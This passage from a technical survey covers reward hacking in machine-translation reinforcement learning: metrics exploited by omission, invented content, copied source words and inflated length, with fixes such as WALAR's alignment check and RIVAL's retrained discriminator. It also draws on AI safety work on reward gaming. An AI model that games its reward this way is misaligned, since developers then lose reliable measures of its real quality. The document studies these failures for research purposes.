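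The other check is word alignment. A language model turns each word of the source and the translation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. Two words count as a pair if their lists are similar enough when compared in both directions. With $m$ words in the source, $n$ in the translation and $A$ pairs, the full reward for a translation in the right language is

$$r = \text{MetricX} + 20\cdot\frac{2A}{m+n}$$

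The fraction is the F1 score, a standard average of the share of source words that have a partner in the translation and the share of translated words that have one in the source. Omissions lower the first share, and invented words lower the second. For example, if the source and translation have 20 words each and form 16 pairs, the alignment part contributes 16 points. Adding ten words that match nothing in the source reduces it to 12.8. Leaving out half of the translation, along with half of the pairs, reduces it to 10.7.

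A translation model can also exploit alignment by copying source words into the translation, because a copied word aligns perfectly with itself. To prevent this, another program removes any foreign-language text from the translation before the reward program checks the language and counts the aligned pairs.

The table shows how each part of the reward affected LLaMAX. The last two columns are averages for translation from seven major languages. spBLEU is BLEU calculated on pieces of words. The researchers gave every translation in the wrong language the lowest possible xCOMET score.

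| Training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| WALAR | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The references averaged 62.0 tokens. The language check alone almost eliminated translations into the wrong language, but spBLEU was still lower than before training. Adding word alignment brought the average translation length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU by almost 6 points.

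The version without word alignment, however, scored slightly better on xCOMET. Varying the weight of the alignment score produced the same conflict between metrics. As the weight rose from 0 to 20, average spBLEU on development data rose from 12.88 to 19.71, while MetricX got worse, from −4.38 to −5.27. At 25, all the scores fell. The researchers chose 20, based on spBLEU, because they suspected that training on one neural metric had inflated the scores on the others.

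Native speakers compared LLaMAX's translations from before and after WALAR training, shown in random order. On Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the new model in 42% of cases and rated 34% as ties, which leaves 24% for the old one. On English–Kannada, they preferred the new model in 51% of cases and the old one in about 10%. So a patched metric can improve translation without references. No readers compared WALAR with the version that had only the language check, so the evidence for word alignment comes from spBLEU and length.

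Word alignment also brings back BLEU's bias against free translation. The German sentence "Der Minister wird diese Woche nicht zurücktreten." has eight tokens, including the full stop. In the false translation "The minister will now resign this week.", every token except "now" has a direct counterpart, so seven pairs out of eight give an alignment score of 17.5. In the faithful translation "The minister is staying in office this week.", perhaps only five tokens do, which gives 11.8. If MetricX deducts 5 points from the false translation for a major error and none from the faithful one, the false translation still scores higher, by 12.5 to 11.8. Comparing meanings in context may match "staying in office" with the German verb phrase and narrow this gap, but the reward favours literal wording.

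### Metric interference

Both research groups saw a model's score on one metric rise because the model had trained on a related metric. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference, which occurs when developers evaluate a system with the same metric they used to build it, or a similar one. The score rises partly because the system has adapted to the metric's mistakes.

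Interference can also occur without reinforcement learning. In one experiment, Pombal and colleagues used three QE metrics to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million and trained a separate model on each selection. Each metric gave its highest score to the model whose data it had selected. Nearly all the metrics, including BLEU, also scored these models above one trained on random examples, so the models had really improved, but the scores couldn't be used to tell which selection was best.

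The effect was stronger when a metric chose the final translation. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a model generates several candidate translations (20 here). A metric scores each candidate using the others as references, and the program outputs the one with the highest average score. The table shows English–Chinese results for Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. The first row shows ordinary decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step.

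| Candidate chosen by | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised COMET by more than a point, a gain that would normally mean people almost always prefer the new system. But BLEU fell by four points and BLEURT fell slightly. COMET and chrF disagreed on whether the translation had improved for about a third of sentences, and in most of those it was COMET that showed an improvement. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

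The usual precaution is to evaluate with a metric other than the reward. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes, but most neural metrics are trained on the same WMT ratings and start from similar language models. In the other three translation directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, choosing translations by BLEURT also raised their COMET scores, and vice versa.

A language model acting as judge is no harder to exploit. When Prometheus 2, a model built to rate other models' output, selected the Chinese–English translations, its rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF fell by almost three points.

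Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that no metric has influenced. If a system used COMET, the predicted score replaces the real one. The benefit was small. On a measure of agreement with human rankings where 1 is perfect, MintAdjust and plain COMET both scored 0.828. Among the strongest systems, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET scored 0.678. Switching to MetricX or xCOMET would not have helped, since both did slightly worse than COMET, even though some systems had used COMET.

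### Do metrics and people rank different systems first?

The clearest case is a version of Tower-v2 entered in the 2024 WMT evaluation, which used COMET to choose its translations. It ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. The organisers used MetricX and a version of COMETKiwi for the automatic ranking, not COMET itself, so the advantage carried over to related metrics.

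In 2025 the organisers of the WMT general translation task warned participants that the preliminary automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. For the official ranking, described by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation. The warning is consistent with Lavie and colleagues' finding that COMET-22 agreed better with human judgements when systems optimised towards metrics were excluded.

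A metric can disagree with human evaluators even when no model has exploited it. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from Cohere, states that xCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with human evaluation, citing the 2025 results and Cohere's own tests. The 2025 texts were also harder and longer than before, which could have made the metrics less accurate even if no developer had trained on them. Cohere switched to a large language model that judges adequacy and fluency separately, without reference translations. This avoids the known faults of xCOMET and MetricX, but models may learn to exploit the new judge if developers train on it.

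For the 2026 edition, the task description from WMT (2026) again has people evaluate the systems.

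## Does retraining the reward alongside the translator prevent exploitation?

The metrics and reward models in the previous section stayed fixed while translation models trained against them. Once a translation model found a scoring error, such as BLEURT's high scores for hotel reviews, it could keep earning reward from that error. A discriminator keeps training on the translation model's latest output, so it may correct such errors. AI safety researchers were already arguing for rewards that adapt in this way in 2016.

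### The case for a reward that adapts

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe the relationship between a learning system and its reward function as adversarial. The system may be powerful, while the reward function is usually static and can't respond to attempts to game it. They suggest making the reward function an agent too, which could look for cases that the system rates as high reward but a person would label as low reward. They compare this to a generative adversarial network and add that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense".

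Training a translation discriminator follows only part of this plan, because nobody labels the examples as good or bad. Every translation from the current model counts as a negative example, even if it is correct.

In *Reward engineering*, a note on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano describes adversarial training, in which a generator learns by fooling a "distinguisher", as one of several methods that replace an objective that is hard to optimise with a learned proxy. His main reason for wanting such proxies is that human feedback is too expensive to collect for every output. He proposes training a model to predict human judgements and using the predictions as the reward, which is what developers do with COMET. He also suggests combining imitation with human approval by having the person do the task in a way that also tries to fool the distinguisher. In translation, that might mean asking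 translators to keep the machine's wording wherever it is correct, so that only real errors distinguish its output from theirs. Adversarial-NMT and BR-CSGAN used ordinary references, which differ from machine output in style as well as accuracy.

*Concrete Problems* also lists the opposite remedy, which is to train the reward function in advance and then fix it. The system can't influence a fixed reward function, but the function can't improve later either. Retraining gives a translation model some influence over its future reward, because the reward function is trained on the model's own output.

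According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a better reward model could solve reward gaming in principle, but whether this works in practice is arguably one of the biggest open questions about the approach.

### Why retraining might fail

Even with retraining, the translation model can return to an exploit that an earlier reward model had learned to penalize. Suppose the translation model earns a high reward by adding invented sentences. The retrained reward model learns to give additions a low score, and the translation model starts leaving sentences out instead. If the next reward model trains only on the newest translations, it has no examples of additions, and they may score well again.

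Retraining the discriminator also changes the reward, so a change to the translator that raised the reward before an update may lower it afterwards. Developers therefore can't use the reward to track progress. It could rise because the translations are better or because the discriminator has become worse at recognising machine translations.

The two models also have to stay in balance. BR-CSGAN worked only when its discriminator was about 80% accurate at the start, because a much better one gave nearly every translation the same low reward. This is a problem for the safety argument, which requires a checker stronger than the system it checks.

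### An exploit in subtitle translation

RIVAL is the most direct recent test of these ideas in translation. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese video platform Bilibili, wanted to translate colloquial Chinese subtitles into English. They had no human translations, so they used "strong" translations by GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI. The "weak" translations came from the model they wanted to improve, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A reward model learned to score the strong translation $y_s$ of a source text $x$ above the weak one $y_w$ by reducing

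$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_s)-r(x,y_w)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1.

The reward model picked the strong translation 99.5% of the time. Li and colleagues then froze it and trained the translation model against it with GRPO, which compares several translations of the same text. The reward kept rising and the translations stayed a normal length, but some added material that was not in the source. In GPT-4o's evaluation, the quality gap between the model's translations and the strong ones narrowed and then widened. Supervised fine-tuning on the same source texts gave better results.

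The reward model's high accuracy did little to prevent exploitation because the model had compared GPT-4o's translations only with those of the original Qwen model. The two may have been easy to tell apart by style alone, and Li and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to how uniform the data were. As training went on, the translation model produced text unlike anything the reward model had been trained on.

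### How RIVAL retrains the reward

RIVAL turns the two stages of the pilot into a contest over one quantity:

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_\pi)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_s)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the translation model and $y_\pi$ is one of its translations. The translation model tries to raise its own scores. The reward model tries to widen the gap between those scores and the scores of the strong translations. Each round has three steps:

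1. The current translation model translates the source texts, and a program discards translations that are very similar to the strong ones.
2. The reward model trains on the remaining pairs while the translation model stays fixed.
3. The translation model trains with GRPO while the reward model stays fixed.

Adversarial-NMT trained its discriminator continually alongside the generator, but RIVAL updates its reward model only between rounds, and its experiments had three rounds. The reward is frozen within each round, so the translation model can exploit it for a full pass through the data.

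From the second round on, the reward model also trains on some translations from earlier rounds, which should make it less likely to forget old errors. As another safeguard, the published objective includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the translator's output distribution has moved from that of the original model. In the reported settings, however, the penalty's weight is zero, so the experiments didn't apply it. A very low learning rate of $10^{-8}$ may have kept the translator close to its starting point anyway.

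The adversarial reward alone was unstable from round to round, so Li and colleagues gave the reward model a second output that predicts BLEU. Unlike real BLEU, this prediction needs no reference when it scores a new translation, and they hoped it would be less sensitive to mistakes in individual references. Training this output on squared error failed. The model predicted 1.91 for a translation whose real BLEU was 0.64, although BLEU can't exceed 1. With absolute error instead, it predicted 0.67.

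RIVAL's reward model is a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, about ten times the size of the translation model. In BR-CSGAN, such a mismatch would probably have stopped training. The ranking loss may explain why it didn't here. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that the best possible score under this loss is

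$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every translation of $x$. Adversarial-NMT's reward depends on the same ratio but is almost the same for all poor translations, whereas this score still separates them. So a reward model can recognise nearly all of the model's output and still rank it.

### Did retraining help with subtitles?

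GPT-4o rated the subtitle translations from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and consistency of style. The second column shows the average of the four ratings. Li and colleagues used only the adversarial reward for this task, without the BLEU output.

| Model | Average rating | Accuracy | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 | 3.13 | 2.52 | 64.03 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.46 | 2.97 | 65.89 |
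| RIVAL, first round | 3.26 | 2.69 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.68 | 3.28 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.53 | 3.06 | 66.49 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 3.99 | 66.82 |

The first round is essentially the pilot, since its reward model has seen only the original model's translations. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning. After the reward model had trained on the new translations, a second round raised the rating to 3.68, well above fine-tuning. The third round lost part of that gain. Li and colleagues suspect that there are too many possible translations for an adversarial reward alone to guide the model reliably. However, COMETKiwi rose slightly in the third round, so it is unclear whether that round made the translations worse.

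The experiment has no control run in which the translation model kept training on the first reward model for just as long, so some of the second-round gain could come from extra training. In the pilot, longer training against the frozen reward eventually widened the gap in GPT-4o's ratings, which makes this explanation less likely. Three of the four published ratings for the first round are identical to the original model's, which may be a copying error.

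A bigger problem is that GPT-4o wrote the strong translations and also judged the results. When judging, it is given its own translation as the reference, so its translations unsurprisingly scored 4.00 out of 4. Both the reward and the rating therefore measure how much a translation resembles GPT-4o's, and a better translation that differed from GPT-4o's could lose points on both. As a check, three volunteers from outside the study rated some of the translations, and their average scores were close to the ones GPT-4o gave. The improvement on COMETKiwi, which doesn't involve GPT-4o, also suggests that the translations became better and not just more like GPT-4o's.

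### Does the BLEU output help?

Li and colleagues tested the BLEU output on WMT evaluation texts, whose reference translations served as the strong examples. They trained on English–Chinese and Chinese–English.

| Training | English–Chinese BLEU | English–Chinese COMETKiwi | Chinese–English BLEU | Chinese–English COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
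| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
| Adversarial reward, first round | 33.34 | 69.64 | 28.32 | 69.91 |
| Adversarial reward, second round | 31.74 | 70.83 | 27.65 | 71.19 |
| Adversarial reward, third round | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
| With BLEU output, first round | 34.76 | 69.12 | 29.52 | 70.16 |
| With BLEU output, second round | 38.62 | 69.72 | 32.90 | 72.37 |
| With BLEU output, third round | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

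With the adversarial reward alone, BLEU rose in the first round and then fell in each of the next two, while COMETKiwi kept rising. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model wording its translations more freely while keeping the meaning. They may be right, since COMETKiwi was not part of the reward and training did not directly reward exploiting it. But COMETKiwi is also a learned scorer and could share some of the reward model's errors, so it would have taken human ratings to settle the question.

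Adding the BLEU output raised both BLEU and COMETKiwi in both translation directions by the third round. The BLEU gains are partly circular, as they were in BR-CSGAN, but the COMETKiwi gains are not. The final model beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.62 BLEU and 1.21 COMETKiwi on English–Chinese, and by 1.20 and 1.73 on Chinese–English. These gains are modest for the computation required, since RIVAL trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 64 processors and fine-tuning needs no reward model.

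Li and colleagues didn't test the BLEU output on subtitles, the task where the translation model had invented content. So their results show that the BLEU output stabilises training on texts with references, but not that it prevents the exploit that led them to build RIVAL.

One of the paper's examples shows why labelling every current translation as weak is risky. A Chinese sentence says that Peru's government will not force individuals to accept reproductive health services. The reference says that the government did not coerce people "who availed themselves of" those services, which is a different claim. Qwen's translation, that it "would not force individuals to accept services", is closer to the Chinese, yet the reward model learns to score it lower. The program that discards similar pairs can't prevent this, because it keeps pairs in which the translation is correct but worded differently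 from the reference.

The models also got worse at language pairs on which they had not trained. These are the results for German after the third round.

| Training on English and Chinese | English–German BLEU | English–German COMETKiwi | German–English BLEU | German–English COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 | 27.23 | 71.53 | 36.85 | 74.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.16 | 67.88 | 34.69 | 71.19 |
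| Adversarial reward | 23.96 | 69.81 | 34.82 | 72.76 |
| With BLEU output | 25.25 | 68.74 | 35.25 | 72.23 |

RIVAL reduced performance less than supervised fine-tuning did on every measure, but the losses grew with each round. The subtitle model declined less on Chinese–German medical texts, where GPT-4o rated it 2.93 after the third round, compared with 2.94 before training and 2.81 after supervised fine-tuning.

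### A direct comparison with a frozen discriminator

The clearest comparison of a frozen reward with a retrained one comes from work on chatbots. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer like GPT-5-Chat, using only the text of its answers. In their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), a discriminator learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the small model's, and the small model trains on that score with GRPO. GAD trains the discriminator with the same ranking loss as RIVAL but, unlike RIVAL, updates it at every step.

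For comparison, they trained a discriminator on the small model's answers, froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the small model was writing answers up to 1,300 tokens long, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged 329. With the retrained discriminator, training stayed stable to the end. Because the method is so close to RIVAL's, this is good evidence that frequent retraining can stop an exploit that a frozen reward allows. It doesn't show that a retrained discriminator would catch a single mistranslated word, which is harder to detect than an answer four times the normal length.

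Retraining may not have fully removed the preference for length. On the main test set, all five small models' answers became 11% to 36% longer. Ye and colleagues also chose among saved versions of each model partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length. In almost every comparison with the original models or with models fine-tuned on GPT-5-Chat's answers, human evaluators still preferred GAD's answers more than half the time.

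The balance between generator and discriminator mattered here too. Starting adversarial training with an untrained discriminator lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from fine-tuning. For a 3-billion-parameter generator, replacing a discriminator of the same size with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8. RIVAL, however, made progress with a much larger discriminator.

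### Keeping old mistakes in the training data

To address forgotten errors in GAD, Ma and colleagues filled half of each discriminator batch with the small model's earlier answers, each with its prompt and GPT-5-Chat's answer. The small model still trained only on its newest answers. Across two small models and three automatic judges, this raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points compared with GAD. In the one run they analysed in detail, it also reduced the number of times the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below 50% from six to one.

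However, the memory holds only 4,096 comparisons, enough for 16 of the 748 training steps. It can smooth out sudden changes in the reward, but an exploit that disappeared 100 steps ago would be gone from the data. RIVAL replays translations from whole earlier rounds, which should protect better against long cycles, but Li and colleagues don't report results for a version without replay.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), gives more evidence for keeping old data. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train chatbots on people's preferences. They trained a small language model over four rounds, with a new reward model in each. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges and labelled 1,000 new comparisons per round. In the first round, the larger model's scores for the language model collapsed and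 turned negative once the language model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the scores stayed positive even at that distance. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, better than using only the newest or a sample of the same size. But gains slowed after three rounds, and some exploitation remained with every design they tried.

Restarting the language model from its original state in each round also helped. When training continued from the latest version instead, a model that had badly exploited an early reward usually couldn't recover, even with a better reward. RIVAL's published algorithm continues from the latest translation model, which might help explain why its third round went wrong on subtitles.

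The judge in this experiment compared two answers from the same model, so a good answer could win. This setup is closer to the proposal in *Concrete Problems* than a discriminator that treats all the model's output as weak. To do the same in translation, developers would need new human ratings in every round, the expense that discriminators were supposed to avoid.

### What else can anchor the reward?

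Some recent systems combine a retrained discriminator with a fixed task reward, much as BR-CSGAN did with BLEU. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. When rewarded for harmony, the model repeated a few safe chords, even with a KL penalty. Adding a discriminator trained on real chord sequences restored variety without losing harmony. The discriminator received the chords but not the melody, so the fixed reward was needed to measure whether the two matched. BR-CSGAN's BLEU term seems to have served a similar purpose, since that system's discriminator couldn't properly compare a translation with its source.

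They addressed the balance problem by updating the discriminator only when the music model had caught up. After a short warm-up, the discriminator stayed frozen until the average reward from recent output rose above 1.0. Under the reward formula, which is the same as Adversarial-NMT's, that corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63. Twelve musicians found that the new model adapted faster and gave them more control than an earlier one trained without a discriminator. The earlier model had also trained on less varied music, so the discriminator may not account for all of the improvement.

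In mathematics, the reward can have a much more reliable basis because a program can check the final answer. *Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model during training and relies on rule-based checks that identify correct answers with high precision. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a discriminator to find errors in individual stretches of reasoning and also rewards the right final answer. It raised scores on a 2024 mathematics competition by 7.3 points for one model and 10.0 for another. Translation has no equivalent check, so these results are only weak evidence for what a retrained reward could do there.

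A fixed anchor isn't always necessary. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, used one language model as both generator and discriminator. The model writes new examples in the style of a training set, then judges whether examples are real or generated. The probability it gives to the word "Real" serves as the reward. On grade-school mathematics problems, the method, SGALM, raised accuracy from 67.95% to 72.71%, compared with 68.61% for supervised fine-tuning. It also improved results on science questions and programming, but the tests didn't include translation.

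The results are weaker evidence for retraining than the overall gains suggest. A version that never trained the model to discriminate scored 70.58% in mathematics, achieving more than half of the full method's improvement. On science questions it scored 52.58%, compared with 53.02% for the full method, a difference well within the margin of error. After one round of training, the model gave real examples an average score above 0.9 and its own below 0.2. The same imbalance made BR-CSGAN unstable, but SGALM compensated by rescaling the rewards within each batch, as GRPO does.

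Developers can also look for a reward model's weaknesses before using it to train a chatbot. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes training reward models to resist misleading text, then using them to train chatbots. A language model judge preferred these chatbots to ones trained with an ordinary reward model, and they tended to stay closer to the original chatbot. With this method, the reward model doesn't change while the chatbot trains, but it is protected only against weaknesses that the developers' attacks find.

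Translation systems in 2026 have mostly kept their rewards fixed. TranslateGemma combines several frozen scorers, and the WALAR system in *Mending the Holes* adds fixed checks for known exploits. RIVAL's approach could in principle catch exploits that nobody has thought to check for, but no one has yet compared it with a patched metric like WALAR's on the same translation task.
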